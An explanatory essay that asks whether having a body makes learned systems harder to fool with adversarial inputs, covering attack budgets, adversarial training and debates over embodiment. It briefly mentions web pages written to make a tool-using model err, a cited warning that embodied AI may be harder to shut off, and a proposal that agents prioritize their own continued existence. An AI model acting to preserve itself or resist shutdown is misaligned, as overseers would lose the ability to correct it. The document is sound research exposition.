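# Does having a body make learned systems harder to fool? The arguments and the evidence

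## Adversarial inputs and four senses of having a body

An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for in order to make a machine-learning model err. In the standard example, a researcher alters a photograph of a giant panda with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) stops labelling it as a panda. Researchers have known of this weakness in deep neural networks, the layered models behind most present-day AI, since about 2013. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) still described the problem as largely unsolved.

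People rarely make such mistakes. One explanation is that people have bodies. A child learns what a cup is by grasping it, turning it and dropping it, whereas an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. On this view, AI systems are easy to fool because they have never had to move or act in a world. The opposing view is that robustness, the ability to keep answering correctly when inputs change, comes from better training, and that having a body adds little or nothing beyond that. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "easy to fool" and "having a body" can each mean several things.

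### Attacks, budgets and scores

The broad definition of an adversarial input sets no limit on what the attacker may do, but most research adds one. The attacker starts from a natural input that the model handles correctly and may change it by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written as ε. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common cap is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) calls it the most commonly adopted choice for evaluating robustness. The small cap reflects an assumption that such a slight change cannot alter what the picture shows.

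That assumption is convenient, but the cap excludes many adversarial inputs. Borji points out that a slight rotation, which people barely notice, causes a large change in pixel values. Some adversarial inputs don't start from a natural image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns that look to people like static or abstract wallpaper, and networks labelled many of them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. The researchers then retrained handwritten-digit networks to recognise these patterns as fakes, but could still evolve new ones that fooled the networks, even after many rounds of retraining.

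Both kinds of attack are digital, meaning that the attacker edits the numbers that go into the model. In the physical setting that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes, the attacker may know everything about the model but can only change objects that a camera will later photograph. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of a scene and makes a vision model err. In Borji's example, a sticker placed next to a banana makes a network classify the picture as a toaster. The difference between digital and physical attacks matters a great deal for anything with a body. A robot can step to one side and see a sticker from a new angle, but moving helps much less against an attacker who edits every frame of its camera feed, because that attacker can adjust the edit as the robot moves.

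Two scores recur in the experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the error it aims at, which may be any error or one particular wrong answer. Neither number means much without the attack and the budget beside it. Ideally, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, a tester would measure the expected worst-case loss,

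E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], taking the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x,

where f is the model, y the right answer and L a measure of how wrong the output is. In words: for each input find the most damaging change that the budget allows, then average over inputs. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, so testers run the best attack they have, and the robust accuracy they report is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

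Researchers therefore insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes. A defence can scramble the gradient so that standard attacks fail, even though the same inputs would still fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defences, and Carlini and colleagues say that testing only with non-adaptive attacks has "very limited utility". The same caution applies to any claim that a body protects a system, if the attacker did not know about the body.

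### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier, one of the simplest models, shows how an invisible change might matter so much. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 8/255, about 0.0314.

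The attacker does the most damage by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. Each product of input and weight then moves in the same direction by 0.01 × 0.0314, or 0.000314, and the 3,072 changes add up to about 0.96.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, every pixel moves exactly as far as before, but about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change has a typical size (one standard deviation) of √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The chosen pattern therefore shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. If the score starts at −0.5, the attack raises it to +0.46 and flips the decision, whereas a random pattern would need to produce a change of almost 29 standard deviations to flip it.

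Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form. With n inputs, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε per input, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n. It grows in proportion to n, while random noise grows only with the square root of n, so images with more pixels give an attacker more to work with as long as the weights keep their size. They also showed the effect on real data. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%. (That is a large budget, but these images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

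The effect depends on the size of the weights relative to the scores. If the score had started at −20, a shift of 0.96 would not have changed the classification. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes experiments in which linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

Unlike the linear example, a deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score; its effective weights change from one input to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still close enough to linear for the same sum to work. They used this idea to build a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error. The attack works well, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output along the line from an image to its attacked version and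 found more bends there than along random directions, which contradicts the premise that the network is linear in that neighbourhood. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on the causes. The linear example seems to explain how many small changes can add up to a large one, but not why a particular deep network is weak in some directions.

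Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that stays flat around each training example. Ordinary training does not optimize for this, but adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, does. Because the sum does not depend on how the weights were learned, a robot that learned by acting would be just as exposed if it ended up with weights like these. Anyone who expects a body to help therefore has to argue either that acting produces different weights or that it means the input is no longer fixed.

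### Strange poses, and inputs that nobody designed

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, but nobody designed it to cause an error. Examples include a photo taken through a fogged lens and a photo of a bus lying on its side. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at CVPR 2019) did the most to blur the line between such inputs and adversarial ones. The researchers bought 3D models of 30 familiar objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, and rendered pictures of them for Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. The classifier was right 83% of the time on ordinary views. When the researchers placed the objects at random positions and angles, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%. Turning an object about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier got right could be enough to cause an error. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled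 by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, lists bobsled, punching bag and parachute among the wrong labels for vehicles.

The 3% figure probably reflects how small some objects appeared as well as their strange angles. The random placements put objects as much as 28 units deep in the scene, while the ordinary views used camera distances of 4, 6 and 8, and the correct answers were mostly for objects close to the camera.

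Random placement is an out-of-distribution test, since the poses weren't chosen to fool the network. The same paper also includes an adversarial attack, which searches for poses that make the network give a particular wrong label. A search guided by gradients succeeded in a median of 92% of trials and a random search in 78%, although the target labels were ones that random placement had already produced often. The paper calls both kinds of pose "adversarial", and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* places the study on the boundary between out-of-distribution testing and adversarial attacks. Training on strange poses helped mainly with the objects in the training set. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on held-out objects it was still 89.2%.

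Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and networks to choose between two names for a rotated object, so guessing would score 50%. People with no time limit scored 98.9%, and five vision networks averaged 67.1%. Among models that handle both text and images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. Gemini has no body, so a body is not necessary for recognising objects in odd poses. Naming an object and understanding its rotation are separate skills, however. The vision-language models in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) named objects almost perfectly but did much worse when asked whether one picture was a rotation of another.

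Ollikka and colleagues call their own selection of poses "hardly adversarial". The distinction matters because out-of-distribution tests measure an average over some set of unfamiliar inputs, while adversarial tests look for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random draws, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An attacker does not draw at random, and the gap between 0.96 and 0.017 in the linear example shows how much difference that makes. Resisting small adversarial changes does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar inputs either. A model that resists every change within 8/255 per pixel may still fail on a picture of an overturned bus, which lies far outside that limit.

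Measurements show that robustness to attacks and robustness to unfamiliar data are different properties. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 image models separately on pixel attacks, on corruptions such as blur, and on unfamiliar styles such as sketches. Training on a larger dataset improved nearly every quality but lowered the adversarial robustness of Transformers, the architecture behind most large models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, for many natural shifts, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises roughly linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Ordinarily trained models nevertheless have little or no adversarial robustness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on distortions built to be unfamiliar. This is a real success, but it isn't evidence about attacks. Adversarial training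 improved both kinds of robustness in *Beyond Accuracy*, though it lowered ordinary accuracy.

The terms a paper uses are a poor guide to whether an experiment tested adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an "attack success rate" for random noise, standard image corruptions and changes of artistic style, among other things. Nobody searched for those inputs in order to fool the model, so these results belong with the out-of-distribution evidence.

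### Four senses of having a body

Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, found no consensus on what makes an intelligence embodied, or on whether an agent in a simulation can qualify. Their own definition is a purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment, which may be simulated. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition*, treat "intelligence requires a body" as the trivial reading of embodiment and focus on how physical processes and control processes shape each other. For the question of robustness, it helps to separate four senses of having a body, because each attributes the supposed benefit to something different.

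A system has a *body in training* if it learned from the results of its own actions. A disembodied learner trains on supplied data and takes no actions that affect what it observes. The claimed advantage of a body in training is in the weights. A learner that has pushed objects, turned them over and walked around them should come to rely on features that survive those changes, and it should keep that advantage even when a tester freezes the weights and shows it a single still picture. This is fairly easy to test, at least if the disembodied learner gets comparable images. Turning objects over ought to help with strange poses. It is much less clear whether it would help against pixel attacks, because handling an object doesn't produce a coordinated 3% change in every pixel.

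A system has a *body in use* if it can move or act to get new observations before it decides. A classifier trained on downloaded photographs gains a body in use when someone mounts it on a robot that can step sideways, though the network itself may be as weak as before. A body in use should help against patterns that work from only one viewpoint, but not if the tester keeps the camera still or the attacker has made the pattern work across viewpoints.

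A *changing body* is one whose physical form alters while the system learns or evolves. Roy and colleagues describe form as "itself a decision variable", which affects what an agent can learn and which actions it can take. A system with a changing body would naturally be expected to tolerate damage, altered limbs and new terrain, all of which are out-of-distribution conditions. Extending the argument to adversarial inputs requires the further assumption that a controller which has had to work in many bodies relies less on any one sensor reading. That might be true, but it does not follow from the definition.

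Organisms have a *self-maintaining body*, which they build, repair and preserve, and a bad enough mistake kills them. People who stress this sense expect such a system to organise its perception around survival, so a faint pattern with no consequences would have little effect on it. They should also expect machines with nothing at stake to remain easy to fool, even if they move around. This is the hardest prediction to test, because organisms differ from machines in so many other ways. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) offers a weaker version of this view. It approaches embodiment through scarcity, and leaves open whether a system that runs on abundant computation lacks something essential or is a different kind of intelligence.

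### Hard cases

Four systems show where the definitions strain.

| System | Body in training | Body in use | Changing body | Self-maintaining body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera with a classifier | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated robot that learned by trial and error | Yes | Yes, if it can move before it decides | Only if its designers vary its form | No |
| Self-driving car | Depends on its training data | Partly | No | No |
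| Language model that uses tools | Yes, if it learned from its own tool calls | Yes, though not physically | No | No |

Under a broader definition of embodiment, even the fixed camera could count as having a body. *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024) counts a system as embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as battery level or processor load, and does not require the ability to move. A camera that monitors its battery would qualify. There is no obvious reason why this would make it better at recognising a doctored road sign, so this sense of embodiment is of little use here.

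A simulated robot has a body in training, since that requires only that its actions change what it observes next. But it learns the regularities of the simulator. If the benefit of a body is supposed to come from contact with real surfaces and real light, experiments on a robot trained only in simulation test that idea indirectly.

Whether a self-driving car had a body in training depends on how its makers trained it. If they trained the perception network on footage that human drivers recorded, the network learned without a body, even though it now rides in a moving car, because the drivers chose the actions behind the footage. If the system learned to steer from the outcomes of its own steering, it had a body in training. Either way, it has only a partial body in use. The car gets a fresh view of a road sign many times a second as it approaches, but it moves to reach its destination, not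 to check a doubtful sign, so the new views count only to the extent that they can overturn an earlier reading.

The language model is the hardest of the four to classify. It has no limbs or sensors, but it can run a search, read the result and search again before it answers, and its developers can train it on the outcomes of its own tool calls. Taken literally, the definitions of body in training and body in use both include it, but Roy and colleagues' definition, which requires a physical environment, excludes it. The disagreement affects how much protection to expect from tool use. If acting makes a system robust by letting it check its guesses, tool use should help much as arms and legs would. If acting helps because physics limits how an object can change between one glance and the next, tool use should offer little protection, since someone may have written the next web page the model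 opens to make it err.

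## The argument that AI is easily fooled because it has no body

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who works on soft and biological robots, makes the boldest version of the argument. In *The Tip and the Iceberg* (Bongard, 2024), the abstract of a keynote at the computer-vision conference CVPR, he wrote that it is still "laughably easy" to foil the best AI systems with adversarial attacks because they lack embodiment.

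Bongard argues that embodiment "is about change", so putting a deep network in a robot would not be enough. A person grows from one cell into about 36 trillion, and the world as she experiences it changes enormously along the way. He argues that this makes external changes, such as learning to read or drive, easy by comparison. He wants engineers to build machines whose own physical changes prepare them in the same way for external changes, such as new tasks and adversarial attacks. He calls this "morphological pre-training", morphology being the form of a body. A description of the recorded talk, which Kim (2024) reposted in *The tip and the iceberg; deep learning and embodiment*, is more tentative, framed as a question about why embodied AI "might" be safer.

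In an interview with the futures magazine FARSIGHT, Bongard gave two further reasons. The first is that an agent learns cause and effect poorly unless it can "push against the world and have the world push back". The second is that a system without a body is not fragile and so has no "skin in the game", and he considers a machine dangerous if it doesn't realise it may be at risk. Pushing against the world requires a body during training, growth requires a body that changes, and fragility requires a body that maintains itself, so an experiment that supported one of these arguments would be little evidence for the other two. The argument about pushing also fits poorly with the keynote, since a robot running an ordinary deep network can push things and have them push back, and Bongard says that such robots miss the point.

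The growth analogy is weakest for adversarial inputs. A child has months to get used to longer arms, and she finds out when she misjudges a reach. A system under attack has to answer correctly the first time, and may never learn that it was wrong. Growth is also a large change that isn't aimed at the child's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial change is usually small and aimed at the system's weaknesses. The linear example above showed how much this targeting matters. Growth might still help a system resist attacks, but Bongard's abstract does not explain how.

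### Acting to remove irrelevant differences

An older argument, from Pfeifer and Scheier (1998) in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, does offer a mechanism. One object produces different sensor readings from every distance and angle. The regularity that a learner needs is therefore not directly apparent in the data, which makes the task what they call a "type 2" problem. They would rather improve the data than follow the usual approach of improving the learning algorithm. An agent with a body can move so that objects of the same kind produce similar readings, and this turns the task into a much easier "type 1" problem.

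Suppose a robot has to tell small tins, 2 cm in radius, from large ones, 3 cm in radius. Its only sensor measures apparent size, which is roughly radius divided by distance. If the tins stand 20 to 40 cm away, small ones give readings from 0.05 to 0.10 and large ones from 0.075 to 0.15. A small tin at 20 cm and a large tin at 30 cm both give 0.10, and no algorithm can separate them from that number alone. If the robot first pulls each tin to a distance of 10 cm, the readings are 0.20 for small tins and 0.30 for large ones, so a threshold at 0.25 sorts them perfectly.

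Zieba and Bongard (2015), in *An Embodied Approach for Evolving Robust Visual Classifiers*, applied this idea to robustness. A learner that handles objects can cancel differences in position and orientation that are irrelevant to what the object is. It can also exaggerate the differences that matter, as when a person telling edged objects from round ones shifts her grip to feel for an edge. They expected such a learner to overfit less, picking up fewer accidental patterns from its training data. Zieba (2015) makes the link to attacks explicit in a master's thesis supervised by Bongard, *An embodied approach to evolving robust visual classifiers*, writing that deep learning methods can fail spectacularly on "novel or adversarial input". Zieba and Bongard's experiment, in which a simulated robot judged the size of cylinders, tested only unfamiliar positions, so its results are out-of-distribution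 evidence.

The tin example shows how acting could help against an attacker. Before the robot moves, the readings of some tins sit right at the boundary between the classes, so the slightest change can alter the answer. Afterwards, the attacker has to shift the reading by more than 0.05. But a camera image spreads a tin's width over thousands of pixels, and a network trained on such images may base its answer on some other pattern that happens to accompany large tins. Pulling the tin closer leaves a wide margin for apparent size but perhaps almost none for that other pattern, and an attacker will look for the smaller margin. The gain also depends on the robot still being able to pull the tin closer during testing. The older argument therefore relies on the system having a body in use as well as in training, and a test with still pictures would leave out the body in use.

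### The premises, and what would count against them

Put as an argument about bodies in general, the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems without bodies are easy to fool.
2. Creatures with bodies are hard to fool.
3. The body explains the difference.
4. Therefore, machines with the right kind of body would be hard to fool.

The first premise has the most support. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists adversarial examples among several weaknesses of artificial sensory systems and calls adversarial robustness an unsolved problem, though it notes that adversarial training has brought progress. A disembodied learner that withstood adaptive attacks using changes people would barely notice would count against the premise. It would show that a body is unnecessary for robustness, although one might still help. The premise also proves little if machines with bodies are just as easy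 to fool. According to *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), most embodied agents run on deep learning models that share the weakness.

There is some evidence against the second premise, that people and animals are hard to fool. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reports that adversarial examples made for image models also influence human perception. People may also look robust partly because they have faced weaker attacks, since an attacker can use a network's gradients to find inputs that fool it, but nobody can do this to a brain. The premise probably survives if "hard to fool" becomes "harder to fool", which leaves a smaller difference for the body to explain.

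The third premise is the most doubtful. Animals differ from image classifiers in having bodies, but also in their evolutionary history, the wiring of their brains and their years of continuous experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* attributes animals' robustness to the brain's sensory systems, and recommends that researchers work out how those systems form robust representations and build the same into AI. If that worked in a system with no body, it would count against the premise. A defender could answer that brains acquired those representations only because they had bodies. Even if so, a machine could copy the representations without having a body.

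Comparing animals with machines can't separate these explanations, so the useful evidence comes from pairs that differ in little except the body. One such pair comes from Held and Hein's 1963 experiment with kittens, which *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites in support of embodiment. One kitten controlled a carousel by its own movement while another could only watch. Both received the same visual input, yet only the active kitten's vision developed normally. This is good evidence that acting matters to how a kitten learns to see, but the experiment didn't directly test resistance to misleading images.

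Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a body does for a machine what it does for an animal, although the machine learns by different methods and from different materials. "The right kind" of body must also be defined before anyone sees the results.

### Whether the claim can fail a test

Bongard's qualification rules out the obvious test of his claim, which is to attack robots that run on deep networks. If a printed patch fools such a robot, he can reply that its body never changed. For the same reason, a robot of this kind that resisted the patch would not support his claim.

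The claim remains testable because Bongard says what the right kind of body does. It changes physically, and the changes prepare the system for what comes later. A fair experiment would compare two machines with the same learning method, amount of experience and final form, one that had that form from the start and one that grew into it. Both would face adaptive attacks with the same perturbation budget and camera views. If Bongard is right, the machine that grew should have clearly higher robust accuracy. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, made a similar comparison in simulation, using robots that grew from eel-like bodies into legged ones. However, he measured how quickly robust behaviour evolved, not how well the robots withstood an attacker.

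The claim is ambiguous in two ways that could let a defender dismiss a bad result. First, it doesn't specify how much a machine must change. No machine comes close to growing from one cell into 36 trillion, so a defender could always say that the machine had changed too little. Experimenters can limit this excuse by building several machines that change by different amounts. If the claim is true, robust accuracy should rise with the amount of change, so a defender would find it hard to explain why accuracy stayed the same across a wide range.

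The second is whether the change has to be physical, as the keynote abstract puts it. The 2011 robots were simulated. If they count, a training schedule that keeps changing the learner's sensors and limbs prepares the learner, and a computer can run that schedule without any physical body. Someone who thinks robustness comes from better training could readily accept that result. If simulated robots don't count, the claim is more distinctive, but testing it means building pairs of real machines that grow, which is slow and expensive.

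### The objection from self-maintenance

A year before the keynote, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, criticised the usual case for embodied AI. They think that bodies matter a great deal but that most advocates have misunderstood why. Neither is hostile to Bongard's field. Beaulieu worked at the same university as Bongard, and Kriegman had designed organisms out of living cells with him.

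They argue that advocates place the benefit either in the kind of action a robot performs or in the way its actions affect what it observes. The first amounts to saying that moving things takes a machine that moves. That is true of technology generally, just as sorting pictures takes an image classifier. The second, control over one's own inputs, is at most a gain in efficiency. A robot that pushes a cup learns what happens when something pushes a cup, but a disembodied program could learn the same from "a sufficiently large dataset of relevant observables". Collecting that dataset might take great effort, and a robot might learn sooner. In both cases the result is a system that maps inputs to outputs, and its worth depends on how well it does so.

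They also see no reason in principle to treat physical movement as a special source of knowledge. On their account, a language model that helps settle how people use words has a linguistic counterpart to a physical body.

How strong the efficiency argument is depends on what the dataset contains. Bongard's remark about cause and effect is plausible if the disembodied learner gets only the pictures, because watching cups fall is different from knowing what someone did to make them fall. But a dataset can record the actions too. The kitten experiment doesn't settle this, because the passive kitten saw the same things but didn't control the movement, whereas a program can receive a full record of the movements that produced its images. Beaulieu and Kriegman are probably right about what is possible in principle. In practice, a learner that acts may still have an advantage, because it can choose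 the next action that would tell it the most about its current mistakes, and nobody who assembles a dataset beforehand knows what those mistakes will be.

Efficiency may not matter for adversarial inputs, though, because ordinary experience leaves them out, however quickly a learner gathers it. Handling a million cups will almost never produce the coordinated pixel changes of an attack, and neither will looking at a million photographs from the internet.

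Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that living bodies, unlike robots, take part in their own making. Engineers decide what a robot can sense and do, and nothing the robot does changes those decisions unless the engineers have provided for it. An organism builds and repairs the structures with which it senses and acts, and it does so while at risk of falling apart. They contrast this with a phone, which a designer can program to signal that it needs charging. If the battery runs out, the owner can plug the phone in the next day and it works as before, so it has nothing to guard against. Wearing out is not enough to make something alive either, since a soufflé also collapses.

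Beaulieu and Kriegman's main example of something closer to life is the work of the cyberneticist Gordon Pask in the 1950s. Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electric current through it. Several simple controllers competed for the current, and he gave more of it to those whose threads responded to sound. The threads became sensitive to sound although nobody had designed a sound sensor. By contrast, an image classifier will never become sensitive to temperature unless its designers arrange for it, even if temperature would help it classify images. Beaulieu and Kriegman also mention robots that heal their sensors, change shape after damage or consist of living tissue. They say that, with few exceptions, these robots only cope passively with what happens to them. They call such machines "glamour muscles" because the machines imitate the look of life without working to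 maintain themselves.

Beaulieu and Kriegman begin from the "persistent brittleness" of AI, but they do not promise robustness to attack. The benefits they expect from self-maintenance are flexibility and traits that nobody planned, and they acknowledge that a machine whose structure is open to outside forces runs a greater risk of error. If designers have closed a classifier off to sound and heat, an attacker has only the image to work with, whereas a device that can develop new sensitivities might also develop new ways of being misled.

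Bongard and his critics, Beaulieu and Kriegman, agree that putting a deep network in a robot shell is not enough, so neither side's case rests on simply having a body during training or use. Bongard's keynote depends on a body that changes, while Beaulieu and Kriegman's case depends on one that maintains itself. Growing humans have bodies that do both, so the human example can't decide between the two views. A robot that inflates or extends its limbs on a schedule set by engineers could help, because its body would change without maintaining itself. Bongard should expect that robot to gain something from its changes. Beaulieu and Kriegman would consider it another "glamour muscle", since the robot doesn't control what it becomes and loses nothing if the process fails.

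### What other advocates and critics claim

Not all advocates of embodied AI expect it to resist attacks. Paolo and colleagues at Huawei argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards artificial general intelligence. They think large language models make things up and are hard to align with human intentions because the models are static and do not care about the truth. They want agents that learn continuously from the world and prioritize their own continued existence. This is close to the self-maintaining sense of embodiment, although their definition is broad enough to cover a network router that adapts to its traffic.

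They do not claim that embodiment protects a system against adversarial inputs, and they expect bodies to bring difficulties on related problems. Real sensors are imprecise and wear out, and they think that a first-person view makes the noise worse. They call generalisation to unfamiliar situations an open problem that "will likely afflict embodied AIs as well", because acting in the real world keeps exposing an agent to things it never met in training. A service robot that learned in simulation may make mistakes in a real home. They suggest pretraining on internet data, as is standard for disembodied systems, and having the agent estimate its own uncertainty and ask for help when it is unsure. Asking for help might catch an unfamiliar object but would do less against an attack that makes the system confidently wrong.

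Bongard's position seems to have changed little. The organisers Ekkolapto announced a later talk by him on what embodied AI might offer beyond robots that run on foundation models (large general-purpose networks). The description of a panel with Ziyaee, Levin and Bongard, *Embodied Natural Intelligence VS Embodied AI*, contrasts animals' skill at controlling their bodies with robotics, which "remains brittle in comparison". "Brittle" here refers to unreliable physical interaction, not vulnerability to attack.

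Security researchers mostly treat a body as an added vulnerability. According to *ANNIE* (2025), embodied AI systems are "particularly susceptible to input perturbations" because they are built around deep learning. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) argues that a physical body amplifies the risk by letting attackers use adversarial examples made for the real world, and that defences such as adversarial training have not solved the problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey the risks, attacks and defences in *Safety in Embodied AI*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson call the safety implications of embodiment "largely unknown" and warn that it may make a system harder to shut off or to test in isolation.

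Bongard could accept the point about deep networks, since it concerns the robots that he says fall short. The point about physical exposure is harder for him to dismiss, because a machine that had grown into its body would still rely on sensors, and anyone who could get in front of them could show it an adversarial patch.

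## The rival view that robustness comes from training

Many researchers explain adversarial errors by how a network was trained, without mentioning bodies. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs but does not penalise a network for relying on patterns that an attacker can erase. Even with a better training goal, a small network with little data may do badly. These researchers would therefore change the goal, the data or the scale of training. On their view, a body could help only as one way of collecting better data.

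### Training against the worst case

The main remedy is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on their own quick attack, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They took the expected worst-case loss, which testers try to measure on a finished model, and made it the quantity that training minimises:

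min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], taking the maximum over all changes δ within the budget ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and f_θ for the network with those weights. The other symbols are the same as in the formula for testing. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that does the most damage to this network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little damage.

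A training step alternates between the two. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled images and shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
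2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original.
4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 255-step scale and the random shift takes it to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109. That is above the limit of 108, so the program sets it to 108, where it stays. For the next batch, the program computes new attacks against the updated weights. The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as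 an ordinary one.

The program trains networks on strong attacks because nobody can compute the worst one. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search for an attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at different altered images, but the losses were very close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. For comparison, an ordinarily trained network used by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* had 94.78% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying normal images does.

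### Features or bugs

Adversarial training shows that changing the training goal helps, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary goal leaves networks so easy to fool. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks learn patterns in photographs that predict the category well but are so faint that a tiny change reverses them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours these patterns as readily as visible features such as ears and tails.

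"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed to each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

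A made-up example shows how a feature can be both predictive and easy to attack. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in pictures of one class and 0.01 darker in pictures of the other. Individual pixels vary independently around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But if a classifier adds up the differences from mid-grey over 3,072 pixels, the total falls on the correct side of zero by 30.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.9, and the classifier is right about 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift them all towards the other class. The average pixel then moves from 0.01 on the correct side of mid-grey to 0.021 on the wrong side, and the classifier is wrong almost every time.

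Suppose the animals in one class also have tails, that a tail identifies the class 95% of the time, and that no change within the budget can hide one. A classifier that relies on brightness does better on normal pictures, and one that relies on tails does far better under attack. Adversarial training would favour the tail and give up nearly four points of ordinary accuracy. (Real pixels are not independent, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

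Ilyas and colleagues tested the claim with two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. To make the first, they used an adversarially trained network as a guide. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced the same response as the original in the guide's last internal layer. The adjusted picture, which was given the original's label, should carry only the features that the guide uses. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and fairly robust to attack. For the second version, they used an ordinary network as the guide, and the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore passed from one network to another through the data alone, although producing the guide still required adversarial training.

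In the second experiment, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in the wrong category, then labelled it with that category. In one version they moved every label along by one place, so that dogs became "frog" and frogs became "horse". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures scored 43.7% on unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures, where guessing would score 10%. The pictures' visible content pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned what a frog is from the faint alterations, which must therefore resemble something in real photographs of frogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a later paper on the dispute, says that such features look like meaningless noise to people, while robust features usually include recognisable edges and combinations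 of colour.

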